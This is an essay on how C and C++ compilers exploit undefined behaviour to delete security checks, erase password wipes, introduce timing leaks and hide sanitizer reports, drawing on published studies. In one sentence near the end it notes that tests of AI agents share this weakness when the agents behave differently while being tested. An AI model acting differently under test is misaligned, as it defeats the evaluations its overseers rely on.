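# Undefined behaviour in compilers and trust in unread AI-generated code

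## Undefined behaviour and the checks it deletes

C dates from the early 1970s, and C++ is its larger descendant. Most operating-system kernels, databases and web browsers are written in one or both. A compiler turns their source code into machine instructions. The text below often refers to two compilers, gcc, from the GNU project, and Clang, the C and C++ front end of the LLVM compiler project.

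An international standard fixes what a C program means, but it leaves the results of some operations open, and it does so in three ways. *Security Implications Of Compiler Optimizations On Cryptography* (2019) sets the standard's three definitions side by side; in plainer words they come to this:

| Category | What the standard asks of the compiler | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Implementation-defined behaviour | Choose a behaviour and document the choice | How many bits an `int` has |
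| Unspecified behaviour | Choose among the permitted behaviours, with no duty to document the choice | Whether `f(x(), y())` calls `x` or `y` first |
| Undefined behaviour | Nothing | Adding 1 to the largest value an `int` can hold |

A program that depends on the size of an `int`, or on which of two calls runs first, still has a meaning, though that meaning may differ on another machine. An undefined operation makes the entire run meaningless. John Regehr, a computer scientist who has spent years testing compilers, explained why in a 2012 blog post, *It’s Time to Get Serious About Exploiting Undefined Behavior*. The standard describes an imaginary "abstract machine" that carries out a program one step at a time. The compiler must produce code with the same observable behaviour as that machine, meaning the same interactions with the hardware and the operating system. This requirement applies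 only to executions in which every step is defined, so one undefined step removes it for the whole execution, including everything that came before that step. Regehr gives the example of `-1<<1`, which shifts a negative number to the left. The compiler may report success without generating any code at all if this expression is on the first line of a program, or even on the last, so long as nothing ends the program earlier.

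C23, the 2024 edition of the standard, lists 221 numbered items of undefined behaviour in an annex. *Ghosts and Demons* (Uecker, 2026), a status paper for the C committee, divides them into 87 for the core language, 11 for the preprocessor and 123 for the standard library. They range from grave errors, such as writing outside an array, to trivial ones. The second entry in CMU SEI's *CC. Undefined Behavior*, a table for secure-coding work, is a source file whose last line lacks a newline character. Anything the standard omits to define is also undefined. Most of the gaps are still written down, but no comparable list exists for the gaps in an instruction typed to an AI model.

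### Why the language has it

C leaves some behaviour undefined partly because processors differ. *Exploiting Undefined Behavior in C/C++ Programs for Optimization* (Popescu and Lopes, 2025) recounts that C's designers wanted each construct to become a single machine instruction on every processor of the day, but those instructions behaved differently on different processors. Some of these differences remain. *Towards Optimization-Safe Systems* (Wang, Zeldovich and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of shifting a 32-bit 1 left by 32 places, which produces 0 on ARM and PowerPC but 1 on x86. Shifting it by 64 places produces 0 on ARM but 1 on PowerPC and x86. If the standard had required one result, compilers for the other processors would have needed to add a comparison before every shift whose size they could not work out in advance.

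Undefined behaviour also spares C programs the run-time work of catching mistakes. Java programs stop with an error when they reach outside an array, because Java requires a check on every access. C leaves access outside an array undefined, so the compiler need not insert a check, and the programmer has to avoid the error.

Both reasons concern instructions that the compiler may leave out. Compiler developers later found a more powerful use for the same freedom. They assume that undefined behaviour never happens and derive other facts from that assumption. If signed integers never overflow, then `a + b > a` is equivalent to `b > 0`, which is faster to compute. If a 32-bit loop counter never overflows, the compiler can keep it in a 64-bit register and skip a conversion on each pass, which according to Popescu and Lopes speeds up a simple array loop by as much as 40% on some processors. The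 loop optimisation is unobjectionable, but simplifying the comparison causes trouble because programmers write `a + b > a`, or its mirror image, precisely to find out whether an overflow has happened.

### A pointer check that gcc removes

Programs that take data from outside must check that the data fit. Wang and colleagues found checks like the following in the Chromium browser, the Linux kernel and the Python interpreter. Here `buf` is the address where a block of memory starts, `buf_end` is the address where it ends, and `len` is the number of bytes to write, stored as an unsigned integer, which can't be negative.

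```c
if (buf + len >= buf_end) return;   // A: too long for the buffer
if (buf + len < buf) return;        // B: the sum has wrapped round
```

Line A rejects a length that runs past the end of the buffer. Line B catches a length so large that the end address wraps round and passes line A. Suppose addresses are 32 bits wide, so they run up to 4,294,967,295 and then start again from zero. The buffer lies between addresses 4,096 and 8,192, and an attacker supplies a length of 4,294,967,280. On ordinary hardware, adding that length to the buffer's start address gives 4,080. This is less than 8,192, so it passes line A, but it is also less than 4,096, so line B rejects it.

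At least, line B stops it if the compiler has left line B in the program. The reasoning that removes it goes like this:

1. The standard makes pointer arithmetic undefined when the result overflows, because on some older machines with segmented memory the wrapped address would make no sense. In every execution to which the compiler owes anything, then, `buf + len` has not overflowed.
2. `len` cannot be negative. Without an overflow, `buf + len` is at least as large as `buf`.
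3. The condition in line B is therefore false in every execution that counts, and the compiler may write `false` in its place.
4. Nothing can reach the `return` behind a false condition, so the compiler may delete it.

Each of these steps is allowed, because line B would have triggered only in executions with an overflow, and those have no meaning for the compiler to preserve. The machine code therefore goes straight from line A to the write.

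The example is still relevant thirteen years after that paper, and compilers have not all treated it alike. According to LLVM's *Clang 20.1.0 Release Notes*, earlier versions of Clang turned a check of this form into a test of whether the length, read as a signed number, is negative, and gcc did the same. That substitute works with the numbers above, because 4,294,967,280 read as a signed 32-bit number is −16. It catches every wraparound for a buffer in the lower half of memory, so a tester who used only low addresses would have seen the check work. But if the buffer is at address 4,000,000,000, a length of 500,000,000 also wraps round, and the substitute misses it because that length is positive even when read as signed. Since version 20, Clang has replaced the condition with `false`.

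The repair is to compare `len` with `buf_end - buf`, the space available, which involves no addition that could overflow.

### CVE-2009-1897

Line B performs the undefined operation itself, and a strict reader of the standard might say that it got what it deserved. In a flaw in the Linux kernel from 2009 the deleted check was blameless. The flaw, CVE-2009-1897 in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, was in the driver for tun, a virtual network device through which ordinary programs can exchange packets with the kernel. The relevant lines of the function were these:

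```c
struct sock *sk = tun->sk;   // 1: read a field through the pointer tun
if (!tun)                    // 2: is tun a null pointer?
    return POLLERR;          // 3: if so, report an error and stop
```

A null pointer points at nothing and by convention holds the address zero. Lines 1 and 2 are in the wrong order because the code uses the pointer before checking it.

By itself this was a mild defect. The kernel normally blocks access to the page of memory at address zero, so a null `tun` would cause a fault at line 1 and the kernel would kill the process. An attacker who had made that page accessible would get past line 1, but line 2 would catch the null pointer and stop the attack.

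gcc removed lines 2 and 3. Reading through a null pointer is undefined, so in every execution that counts `tun` was not null at line 1. Nothing between line 1 and line 2 changes `tun`, so it is not null at line 2 either, the condition is false, and the `return` is unreachable. Further down, the function writes to an address that it derives from `tun`. With the check gone, an attacker who controlled the page at address zero could steer that write and take over the kernel's privileges.

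These inferences are all ordinary compiler work and have good uses. C programmers often put a null test and a field access together in a macro, so the test is repeated wherever the macro is used. If the surrounding code has already used the pointer, the test is redundant, and the compiler removes it through the same inference that created the vulnerability in the tun driver. The compiler can't exempt security checks because it can't distinguish a null test that guards the kernel from one that came from a macro.

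### Unstable code, defined

Wang and colleagues called this kind of code optimisation-unstable code and defined it independently of any particular compiler. Let $e$ be a statement or expression in a program $P$, and let $P[e/e']$ be the program with $e$ replaced by another fragment $e'$. In a language without undefined behaviour, a compiler may make this replacement only if both programs give the same result on every input. In C, the two programs need to give the same result only on inputs where $P$ has no undefined behaviour, and $P[e/e']$ must have none on those inputs either. On any other input, $P[e/e']$ may do anything.

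C\* is a hypothetical dialect that defines the operations C leaves undefined. In C\*, memory is one flat range of addresses, a null pointer is the address zero, and integers and pointers wrap round when they overflow. The fragment $e$ is unstable if replacing it with some $e'$ is legal under C but illegal under C\*. *A Differential Approach to Undefined Behavior Detection* (Wang, Zeldovich and colleagues, 2016), a later version of the work, describes C\* as the language many programmers mistakenly believe they are writing.

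To find such code automatically they needed conditions that a program could test. Let $R_e(x)$ be true when the input $x$ causes $e$ to run, and $U_e(x)$ be true when $e$ would be undefined on that input. The assumption that the program never does anything undefined is then

$$\Delta(x) = \bigwedge_{e \in P} \big(R_e(x) \rightarrow \neg U_e(x)\big),$$

or in words: for every fragment, if the input reaches it, it is defined there. A compiler may delete a statement $e$ if no input satisfies $R_e(x) \wedge \Delta(x)$.

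For the tun driver, take $e$ to be the `return` in line 3. The program reaches it when `tun` is null. The read in line 1 always runs, and it is undefined when `tun` is null. The condition becomes

$$(\textit{tun} = \text{NULL}) \wedge \big(\text{true} \rightarrow \neg(\textit{tun} = \text{NULL})\big),$$

which no value of `tun` satisfies, so deletion is legal. Leave out $\Delta$ and what remains is $\textit{tun} = \text{NULL}$, which is perfectly satisfiable, so under C\* the statement has to stay. A similar condition covers expressions. The compiler may replace $e$ with $e'$ if no input satisfies $e(x) \neq e'(x) \wedge R_e(x) \wedge \Delta(x)$. For the check `p + 100 < p` and the replacement `false`, that would take a pointer that becomes smaller when it grows by 100 and does not overflow in the process, and there is none.

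STACK, the checker that Wang and colleagues built on this model, uses a constraint solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a formula, to test whether each statement is deletable with and without $\Delta$. STACK ignores a statement that is deletable even without $\Delta$, because it is simply dead code. If a statement is deletable only with $\Delta$, STACK reports it, together with the smallest set of undefined operations responsible. To keep the work manageable, STACK analyses one function at a time. Checking the whole Linux kernel of March 2013 took about an hour and about three million solver queries.

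### How common it was

Before running STACK on real software, the team tested six sanity checks from real programs on twelve C and C++ compilers, adding older versions of gcc and Clang to show the trend. For each compiler, they recorded the lowest optimisation level at which each check turned into `false`. The optimisation level controls how much the compiler may rewrite a program for speed. At `-O0` it should do almost no rewriting, and `-O2` is the usual level for the release build that users receive. The table shows eight of the sixteen compiler versions, and a dash means the check survived at every level.

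| Compiler | `p+100 < p` | `!p` after `*p` | `x+100 < x` | `x+100 < 0`, x positive | `!(1<<x)` | `abs(x) < 0` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gcc 2.95.3 (2001) | – | – | O1 | – | – | – |
| gcc 3.4.6 (2006) | – | O2 | O1 | – | – | – |
| gcc 4.2.1 (2007) | O0 | – | O2 | – | – | O2 |
| gcc 4.8.1 (2013) | O2 | O2 | O2 | O2 | – | O2 |
| Clang 1.0 (2009) | O1 | – | – | – | – | – |
| Clang 3.3 (2013) | O1 | – | O1 | – | O1 | – |
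| Microsoft msvc 11.0 | – | O1 | – | – | – | – |
| Texas Instruments 7.4.2 | O0 | – | O0 | O2 | – | – |

Some programmers had blamed recent versions of gcc, but a gcc from 2001 was already deleting an overflow check. The later versions delete more, mostly because gcc 4 acquired a better analysis of the range of values a variable can take. The entries at `-O0` are the awkward ones. The developers of the Postgres database had lowered their optimisation level to protect themselves, and the table shows that to be an unreliable defence. Upgrading a compiler can also remove a check from source code that nobody has touched. (Undefined behaviour is only one of the reasons why a program may work in one build and fail in another.)

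Between July 2012 and March 2013 the team ran STACK on kernels, databases, media players and security libraries and sent patches to the developers, who confirmed and fixed 160 new bugs. The Linux kernel had 32 of them and the media libraries FFmpeg and Libav had 21. Null pointers caused 44 of the bugs, pointer overflow caused 29, and signed overflow and oversized shifts caused 23 each. All eleven reports for Kerberos, a widely used login system, were real bugs, and an attacker could have exploited one of them over the network.

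The team then ran STACK on the Debian Linux distribution. Of its 17,432 packages, 8,575 contained C or C++ code, and STACK found at least one piece of unstable code in 3,471 of these, or 40%. Unlike the 160, this figure rests on reports that nobody checked one by one. The best available guide to their accuracy is Kerberos and Postgres, where the team did examine every report. Only 4 of the 79 were false warnings, meaning redundant tests that a compiler can drop without harm. Another 26, all in Postgres, were what the team calls time bombs, checks that no compiler in the survey could yet delete. The 40% is therefore best taken as the share of packages with code that the language rules allow a compiler to remove, and that one might remove now or later. The share with an exploitable hole must have been far smaller. The 40% could also be too low, since STACK did not look for every kind of undefined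 behaviour and missed three of a set of ten known cases.

### Undefined behaviour on a working desktop

STACK analyses code without running it. With a sanitizer, the compiler instead inserts checks into the program that report errors, such as undefined behaviour, while the program runs. Ruohonen and Sierszecki (2026), in *Undefined Behavior in C and C++*, used one to measure how much undefined behaviour occurs on an ordinary Linux desktop. In May 2026 they recompiled nearly all of a Gentoo Linux system with gcc's undefined-behaviour sanitizer enabled, then carried out 59 everyday tasks, such as logging in, adding 2 and 2 in a calculator, and watching a YouTube video.

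Thirty-six of the tasks triggered at least one warning. Together they produced 10,914 warnings from 32 programs and libraries, counting each line of source code once. Just logging in to the desktop produced more than 500.

Mesa, the library that draws graphics, accounts for 10,723 of the warnings, which leaves 191 for everything else. Nearly all the warnings are of one type, concerning virtual table pointers, the hidden fields that tell a C++ program which version of a function to call for a given object. This concentration may well come from one coding habit, or one weakness in the sanitizer, repeated thousands of times. Signed integer overflow, the textbook example of undefined behaviour, hardly appeared. Two tasks, playing a video and converting a PDF file, gave hints of a buffer overflow, and those probably deserve attention before the virtual table warnings.

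A warning is evidence that a particular line did something the sanitizer classes as undefined during that run. It is not evidence that the compiler deleted a check as a result, that the program's output was wrong, or that an attacker could exploit the behaviour. Ruohonen and Sierszecki did not look at the source code behind the warnings, and they expect some to be false. The absence of warnings proves even less, because a sanitizer examines only the code that runs, with the values used in that run, and this one is known to miss a good deal. Firefox and LibreOffice are missing from the results because they would not compile with the sanitizer on.

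The experiment does show that everyday software constantly executes undefined operations, usually without causing problems. Regehr had seen the same thing in 2012 with a checker for integer errors. It found undefined operations in most of the programs in a standard benchmark suite, and also in gcc and Clang, even when compiling an empty file. Read literally, the standard guaranteed nothing about either compiler's behaviour. In practice the programs work because compilers exploit only some of what the standard permits, and which part they exploit changes from version to version.

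### Whose fault it is

Programmers and compiler writers have been arguing about how compilers treat undefined behaviour for twenty years. In 2005 a Postgres developer complained of gcc's "creative reinterpretation of basic C semantics". Two years later, a compiler developer responded to a bug report about a deleted overflow check by saying that the programmer had written "broken code". Wang and colleagues quote both.

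Victor Yodaiken, an operating-system developer, has been the most persistent advocate of the programmers' case. In *undefined behavior in c is a reading error* (2021), he points to the official Rationale for the standard, which explains undefined behaviour as a "license not to catch certain program errors that are difficult to diagnose". He finds no sign that anybody meant this to let a compiler assume that overflow never happens and delete the test for it. In an earlier essay, *undefined behavior and the purpose of c* (2018), he accuses compiler developers of seizing on the phrase "imposes no requirements" in the definition. A note to the definition says that undefined behaviour may range from ignoring the situation, through doing whatever is characteristic of the machine, to stopping with an error message. Yodaiken takes the note as a guideline, and he thinks deleting a check falls outside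 it. He also makes a practical argument in *How ISO C became unusable for operating systems development* (2022), that the people who write operating systems have given up on the standard language and work in private dialects of C.

Compiler writers rely on the wording of the C standard, which imposes "no requirements" on undefined behaviour. The standard also permits ignoring the situation, and a compiler that optimises as if overflow never happened is, in a fairly natural sense, doing that. Compiler writers acknowledge that the result is unpleasant. Chris Lattner, the original architect of LLVM, wrote that "many seemingly reasonable things in C actually have undefined behavior", a remark that Yodaiken quotes against him in *C STANDARD UNDEFINED BEHAVIOR VERSUS WITTGENSTEIN* (2018). They also argue that the alternative isn't feasible. To keep the tun check and still remove the useless test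 inside a macro, a compiler would have to know which of the two the programmer cared about, and the source code does not record that. When a reader of Regehr's post asked why compilers do not simply warn people, Regehr replied that producing fast code and producing good diagnostics are almost entirely separate jobs.

Wang and colleagues agree with compiler writers that discarding unstable code is not a compiler bug. But Postgres suggests that telling programmers to be careful is not enough, because its developers were experts who were trying to be careful. Their code for dividing 64-bit integers had to handle −2⁶³ divided by −1, whose result is one too large to fit. They divided first and then checked the quotient for overflow. On 64-bit x86 machines that division halts the program, so anyone allowed to send a one-line query could crash the server. The developers had tried the same division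 in 2006 and decided that it "seemed OK", probably because they tried it on a 32-bit machine, where a library routine performed the division and returned a wrapped value. Wang and colleagues offered a patch that compared the number with −2⁶³ directly. The developers instead used their own test, which negated the number and checked its sign. Negating −2⁶³ is also undefined, so the new test was unstable code too.

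There is also no neutral way to assign blame after the fact. *CISB-Bench* (Pradhan, Saini and colleagues, 2026) sorts 429 small C programs from gcc and LLVM bug reports by whether the compiler created a security problem, and counts 280 in which it did. In 25 of those, the programmer's code contained undefined behaviour and compilation made the consequences worse. The paper labels these 25 "policy-dependent" so that readers who think compilers aren't responsible for what happens to code with undefined behaviour can exclude them.

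The C committee and compiler developers have both made concessions, though compilers also continue to exploit more undefined behaviour. Uecker records that by August 2026 the committee had voted to remove the undefined behaviour from 45 of the 221 items for the next edition of the standard. For programmers who know they need them, gcc and Clang have options that define the contested operations. `-fwrapv` makes signed integers wrap round, and `-fno-delete-null-pointer-checks` would have preserved the null check in the tun driver. According to LLVM's *Clang Release Notes*, the newest version, Clang 23, lets programmers mark individual types so that their overflows wrap or stop the program, and it keeps null checks by default when compiling Windows kernel code. It also deletes more writes to objects whose lifetime has ended, and bases new optimisations on a newly undefined kind of pointer arithmetic.

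### What the optimisations buy

Deleting some checks may be acceptable if exploiting undefined behaviour makes programs much faster. Compiler developers had long assumed that it does, but nobody had measured the speedup systematically until Popescu and Lopes. They identified 18 ways in which LLVM exploits undefined behaviour and made it possible to turn each one off, using six existing compiler options and writing twelve new ones. They then compiled 24 programs, totalling 7.3 million lines, with each one turned off on its own and with all of them turned off together, and ran 129 performance tests on an Intel, an AMD and an ARM server. They treated differences below 2% as noise.

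On average the switches made little difference to speed. The Intel and AMD machines barely slowed down, because modern processors of that class can run a few extra instructions without taking longer. The ARM machine slowed down more, except with link-time optimisation, in which the compiler works on the whole program at once instead of file by file. The ARM programs then ran slightly faster on average when the compiler did not exploit undefined behaviour.

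Averages can hide large slowdowns in a few programs, so they also traced twelve of the larger changes to their causes. The worst was a 13% slowdown in simdjson, a fast JSON parser, and link-time optimisation recovered all of it. They judged that moderate improvements to LLVM would eliminate five smaller losses, from about 2% to 4%. Only two losses looked permanent, 4% in another simdjson test and 3% in the SQLite database. Another change came from a bug in the program under test, and two were improvements. The larger improvement, 7%, came from a loop that happened to be placed at an address where it ran faster.

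Popescu and Lopes switched off the inferences that deleted the checks in this section, among others. Of the cases they traced, keeping null checks reduced performance most in a compression program, by 3.2%. Giving up the assumption that pointer arithmetic stays in bounds slowed an image encoder by 4%. Both losses are recoverable, so the speed argument for these inferences looks weak, at least for LLVM and the programs they tested. A program that spends all its time in one tight loop could slow down more. Popescu and Lopes also warn that they may have missed some of the places where LLVM exploits undefined behaviour, although they searched for them with Alive2, a tool that checks LLVM's optimisations.

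Their result does not cover all undefined behaviour, because they left out errors that would take a lot of overhead to guard against. A compiler can easily guard against division by zero by testing the divisor first. Guarding against a write outside an array is harder, because the program would have to keep the bounds of every block of memory with every pointer to it. *Ghosts and Demons* (Uecker, 2025), an earlier edition of the committee paper, likewise sets memory errors apart, because detecting them is hard or adds a lot of overhead unless the compiler breaks the conventions that let existing compiled programs work together. Turning off an optimisation stops the compiler from assuming that out-of-bounds writes never happen, but does not catch them. Catching errors slows programs far more than turning off an optimisation does. Popescu and Lopes cite measurements of gcc's and Clang's protective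 options in which some benchmarks took almost three times as long to run with every option on.

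## Programs that work in the debug build and fail in the release build

Programmers usually develop with a debug build, which has extra checks and little optimisation, and give users an optimised release build of the same source. Sometimes only the release build fails. *Surviving the Release Version* (CodeProject, 2001), by a specialist who had worked on optimising compilers since 1969, describes symptoms of memory faults, dialog boxes that never open, and wrong results. An optimisation-dependent bug is a fault that appears at one optimisation level but not at another, with the same source files and input.

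Some programs fail only in the release build because the compiler deleted a check, as it did in the tun driver. Other such failures don't require clever inference by the compiler, and some don't involve undefined behaviour.

### Ordinary causes

The first function below should return 1 if an array contains a key and 0 otherwise, but its author forgot to set `found` to 0.

```c
int found;
for (int i = 0; i < n; i++)
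    if (a[i] == key) found = 1;
return found;
```

C does not clear local variables, and reading one before it has been given a value is undefined behaviour. In practice, when the key is absent, the function tends to return whatever was already in that memory. According to Microsoft's compiler documentation, that is more likely to be zero in a debug build than in a release build, so the debug build gives the right answer by luck. The compiler's `/RTCs` option therefore fills each function's local variables with a nonzero value, the byte 0xCC according to Microsoft's C++ team. `found` then starts at −858,993,460, and the mistake shows up during development. The option does not expose the mistake if the flag should have started at 1, because C treats any nonzero number as true. Microsoft's */GZ (Catch Release-Build Errors in Debug Build)* describes an older option with the same purpose, which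 did not work with optimisation switched on and so never checked the build that users received.

Memory errors can also stay hidden in the debug build. Microsoft's *Common Problems When Creating a Release Build* attributes about ninety percent of apparent failures that occur only in the release build to the layout of the heap, the memory that a program requests while it runs. Microsoft's debug heap puts guard bytes around each block, so a write just past the end of a block is harmless, but in the release build the same write may overwrite other data. The ninety percent figure is best taken as a rule of thumb for Microsoft's tools.

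Assertions, which stop the program if a condition is false, cause a different problem because release builds usually leave them out. Microsoft's *Release Builds* gives their absence as one reason these builds are smaller and faster.

```c
assert(remove_first(queue) == job);
```

This assertion also takes a job off a queue. In the release build, the preprocessor, which edits the source text before compilation, removes the line, so the job stays on the queue and the program may run it again. The optimiser does not cause this difference, because the compiler receives a different program in each build.

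Floating-point arithmetic can change because of where the compiler keeps a number.

```c
double n = 1.0 / step;    // step is 0.1, read from a file
int count = (int)n;       // drop the fraction
```

The `double` nearest to 0.1 is slightly too large, so the exact quotient is about 9.9999999999999994. Rounded to a 64-bit `double`, that becomes exactly 10. But the original floating-point registers of x86 processors hold 80 bits, enough to keep the difference. A debug build of a 32-bit Linux program stores `n` in memory as a `double`, which rounds it to 10. An optimised build may keep `n` in its register, and then `count` is 9. The standard requires the compiler to drop the extra digits on assignment, but gcc's default setting skips that step for speed. On 64-bit x86, compilers normally use newer registers that round every result. But on processors that can multiply and add in one instruction,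 the optimiser may fuse the two operations and skip a rounding, so `x*x - y*y` can differ from zero even when `x` equals `y`.

The last cause is timing. A data race occurs when two threads access the same memory, at least one of them writes to it, and nothing fixes the order of the accesses.

```c
start_thread(load_settings);   // mostly waits for the disk
build_tables();                // pure computation
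use(settings);                 // has the loading finished?
```

Suppose one thread loads settings from disk in 50 milliseconds while another builds tables, which takes 200 milliseconds in the debug build. The settings are always ready before the tables are finished. Optimisation cuts the table-building to 40 milliseconds but cannot speed up the disk, so the program now uses half-loaded settings. Data races are also undefined behaviour, so the optimiser can cause failures directly as well as by changing the timing. For example, if a loop waits for another thread to change a variable, the optimised code may read the variable once, keep the value in a register and never leave the loop.

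Compiler developers run into these bugs too. Sam James, in *[cmake] Disable GCC lifetime DSE*, a change to LLVM's build instructions, recorded that LLVM crashed when gcc compiled it with link-time optimisation. Some of LLVM's data structures relied on values left in an object's memory after its lifetime had ended, and gcc was allowed to delete the writes that put them there. The change stopped gcc from deleting those writes until somebody could repair the code.

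### Erased writes and surviving passwords

A program can also contain no mistake by the standard's rules and still lose a protection in the release build. Careful programs overwrite a password once they have finished with it, so that a later leak of memory contents won't reveal it:

```c
char pwd[64];
fgets(pwd, sizeof(pwd), stdin);    // read the password
/* ... compute a hash from it ... */
memset(pwd, 0, sizeof(pwd));       // fill it with zeros
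return hash;
```

Nothing reads `pwd` after the `memset`, so the zeros cannot affect the result, and the compiler removes the call. This optimisation, dead store elimination, is routine and useful. In November 2002, Howard warned in *When scrubbing secrets in memory doesn't work*, a message to a security mailing list, that the optimisation left passwords in memory. Black-box tests cannot detect this fault, according to Radical Notion's *CWE-14*, a copy of the fault's entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses. Such tests check only a program's input and output, and here the output is right.

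In *The Correctness-Security Gap in Compiler Optimization*, D'Silva, Payer and Song call it a correctness-security gap when an optimisation preserves what a program computes but breaks a security guarantee expressed in its source code. They assume that the optimisation is sound and that the compiler implements it correctly. For example, researchers have used more than one method to prove dead store elimination correct.

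The password survives even though the proofs are valid, because they compare only the values the program can still use. Each proof establishes semantic preservation, which means that the translated program does only what the source program's meaning allows. It does this by matching the program's state, made up of those values, before and after the optimisation. This leaves out the state of the underlying machine, including the contents of abandoned memory, the layout of the stack and the time each step takes.

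D’Silva and colleagues found the same gap in other standard optimisations. Suppose a program stores a secret in a variable only if a flag shows that it is running with the right privileges. If the compiler predicts that the flag will usually be set, it may store the secret first and replace it with zero if the flag is unset. The variable ends up with the same value as it would without the optimisation, but the secret has been in memory during an unprivileged run. Inlining, which copies a function's body into its caller, can keep a secret in memory for as long as the caller runs. D’Silva and colleagues do not call these compiler bugs, because nobody designed the compilers to meet these security requirements.

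A compiler could not easily check for such leaks either. Deng and Namjoshi (2016) showed that an algorithm can decide in polynomial time whether a given removal of dead stores is correct, so the work grows manageably with program size. Whether the same removal has introduced a new leak is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer the question for every program. They offered an approximate test that errs on the side of safety, and proved that several other optimisations are secure whenever they are correct.

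Programmers tried to stop the optimiser from removing code that erases sensitive data. Yang, Johannesmeyer and colleagues (2017), in *Dead Store Elimination (Still) Considered Harmful*, examined eleven well-known security projects and found that no two used the same set of techniques. Four used techniques that could fail, four had a sound function but did not use it consistently, and three used a sound function consistently. One common trick puts the erasing function in a separate file, where the compiler cannot see that it only writes zeros. Link-time optimisation defeats this because it works across files. Another trick calls `memset` through a pointer that the program must read again each time. This worked on every compiler they tried, though the standard does not guarantee it.

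In January 2016 the developers of OpenSSH, a remote-login program, patched a flaw that let a malicious server read a user's private keys. Yang and colleagues attribute the flaw to faulty erasure combined with a bug that disclosed the contents of memory. The C23 standard has since added `memset_explicit`, an erasure function that compilers are not meant to optimise away. It erases only the copy that the programmer names, and the compiler may have made others.

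### Constant-time code that leaks

Cryptographic code must often hide how long it takes. If a program runs one branch when a bit of the secret key is 1 and another when it is 0, an attacker who measures the running time precisely enough may recover the bit. Memory accesses can leak in the same way, because some addresses respond faster than others. Constant-time code avoids any branch or memory address that depends on a secret. To choose between `x` and `y`, for example, it uses arithmetic instead of an `if`:

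```c
uint32_t mask = create_bitmask(bit);  // all ones if bit is 1, else zero
return (x & mask) | (y & ~mask);
```

Both values go through the same operations whatever the bit is. But an LLVM pass that simplifies arithmetic can recognise this pattern as a choice between two values and replace it with a single "select" operation. The processor-specific part of the compiler then translates that operation. On 64-bit x86 the result is sometimes a conditional move, which involves no branch. On RISC-V it may be the very branch the programmer was trying to avoid.

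In *Breaking Bad*, Schneider, Lain and colleagues (2024) measured how often compilers introduce leaks of secret keys into real cryptographic libraries. They tried to compile eight libraries for six kinds of processor, with gcc versions 5 to 13 and LLVM versions 5 to 18, at up to seven optimisation levels. Of 6,608 planned binaries, 5,716 compiled. They recorded eight runs of each cryptographic routine in an emulator, varying the secret key and keeping everything else the same, including the random numbers. Any difference in the sequence of instructions or memory addresses therefore had to come from the key. They then used a hand-maintained list to filter out leaks that were already in the source code.

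The study found at least one secret-dependent branch in 429 binaries (7.5%) and at least one secret-dependent memory access in 368 (6.4%). Five of the eight libraries were affected, including HACL\*, whose developers had formally proved its source code free of such leaks. LLVM versions 13 to 15 compiled one of its selection functions into branches on RISC-V and 32-bit x86 at every level except `-O0`. Turning optimisation off does not always prevent these leaks. With gcc on 32-bit x86 and MIPS, a routine for adding 128-bit numbers in the Botan library leaked at `-O0` because the compiled code skipped an addition when the carry was zero.

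The percentages describe the combinations that Schneider and colleagues chose, which include rare processors and settings that the libraries do not officially support. Common processors had fewer leaks. The team did not show that an attacker could recover a key from each leak. Their total of 13,341 leaks is inflated, because one pattern in Botan could appear more than a hundred times in a single test. They may also have missed some leaks, because eight runs are not enough to rule them out in a binary. Code that had compiled safely looked fragile too, since leaks appeared when the team made harmless changes to the source, such as moving the selection into its own function.

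A programmer needs some way to tell the compiler that timing matters. Trail of Bits' *Introducing constant-time support for LLVM to protect cryptographic code* (2025) describes a built-in selection operation for this, which the compiler must translate without a branch at every optimisation level. The security company reported that, in early tests with Schneider's group at ETH Zürich, the operation preserved constant time at all the levels tested. The patches were still changing in May 2026, when Alexandre (2026), in *[ConstantTime] Native ct.select support for ARM64*, posted a revision. LLVM's list of main changes for version 23 does not include the operation.

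### When the optimiser removes the alarm

Sanitizers can miss bugs that do involve undefined behaviour, because the optimiser also works on programs that contain sanitizer checks. Isemann, Giuffrida and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Look UB*, built a small login program with three memory bugs adapted from real software, and compiled it with Clang's sanitizers. At `-O0` the sanitizers caught a buffer overflow and the use of an uninitialised value, then a memory leak once those two were fixed. At `-O1` and `-O2` they reported nothing. The `-O1` build always stopped with a false message about failed memory allocation, and the `-O2` build accepted any password.

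In one of their simpler examples, the compiler removes an overflow before a sanitizer can report it. A program tries to write five bytes of zeros into a four-byte structure. AddressSanitizer, which detects invalid memory accesses, marks the surrounding memory as forbidden and would catch the write to the fifth byte. But LLVM shortens the write to four bytes to match the structure's size, so there is no overflow to report. The bug is still in the source, and a program built with another compiler or optimisation level may write all five bytes.

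Clang is prone to optimising away errors before a sanitizer can report them, because it inserts the checks of AddressSanitizer and MemorySanitizer, which looks for uninitialised values, after most of the optimisation. It inserts the undefined-behaviour sanitizer's checks before optimisation, and most of them remained afterwards. Isemann and colleagues generated random programs and looked for ones that produced a sanitizer report only when compiled without optimisation. After about 100,000 hours of processor time, they had found 17 optimisations in Clang that could remove a report. A shorter search found five in gcc.

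They then looked for real bugs that these optimisations had hidden and found 19, in programs including Linux Containers and Wine, which runs Windows software on Linux. Ten were memory leaks, which are usually mild, and only one was a buffer overflow. The danger in the login program is therefore real but probably uncommon. A modified Clang that preserved the checks added only 4% to the overhead.

### Evidence belongs to the artefact

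Running the sanitizers at `-O0` avoids most of this trouble, but the tested program then differs even more from the one users run. Memfault's *Pocket article*, written for embedded developers, makes the basic objection to separate debug and release settings: "we end up with a different executable". A test result for one artefact applies to another only if the two are the same in every respect the user relies on.

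A program's debug and release builds often agree. They must produce the same output if the program has no undefined behaviour, does not depend on choices that the standard leaves open, and reaches a correct compiler as the same text in both builds. A test that checks a sum in the debug build is then good evidence about the release build. That test does not show whether the release build erases passwords, because the standard does not require the two builds to agree on that. HACL\*'s proof has the same limitation, because it covers the source code, while an attacker times the binary. The same limitation applies to tests of AI agents that behave differently when they are being tested.

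Developers can test the release build itself, but this doesn't catch every problem. Memfault's author reports never having met a serious obstacle when debugging optimised code, which weakens the usual argument for keeping a separate debug build. But a release build without assertions can enter a bad internal state without reporting it, and ordinary tests still miss a password that should have been erased from memory. Users may also run a different build from the one the developer tested, because Linux distributions compile many packages themselves, with their own compilers and settings.

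Sanitizer runs belong alongside those tests, but combining sanitizers can change which bugs they find. Isemann and colleagues found that adding the undefined-behaviour sanitizer to AddressSanitizer exposed overflows that AddressSanitizer alone had missed, because the extra checks interfered with optimisation. But adding it to MemorySanitizer could hide an uninitialised variable, even at `-O0`. Running those two separately avoids the conflict, though the runs still cover only the inputs tried.

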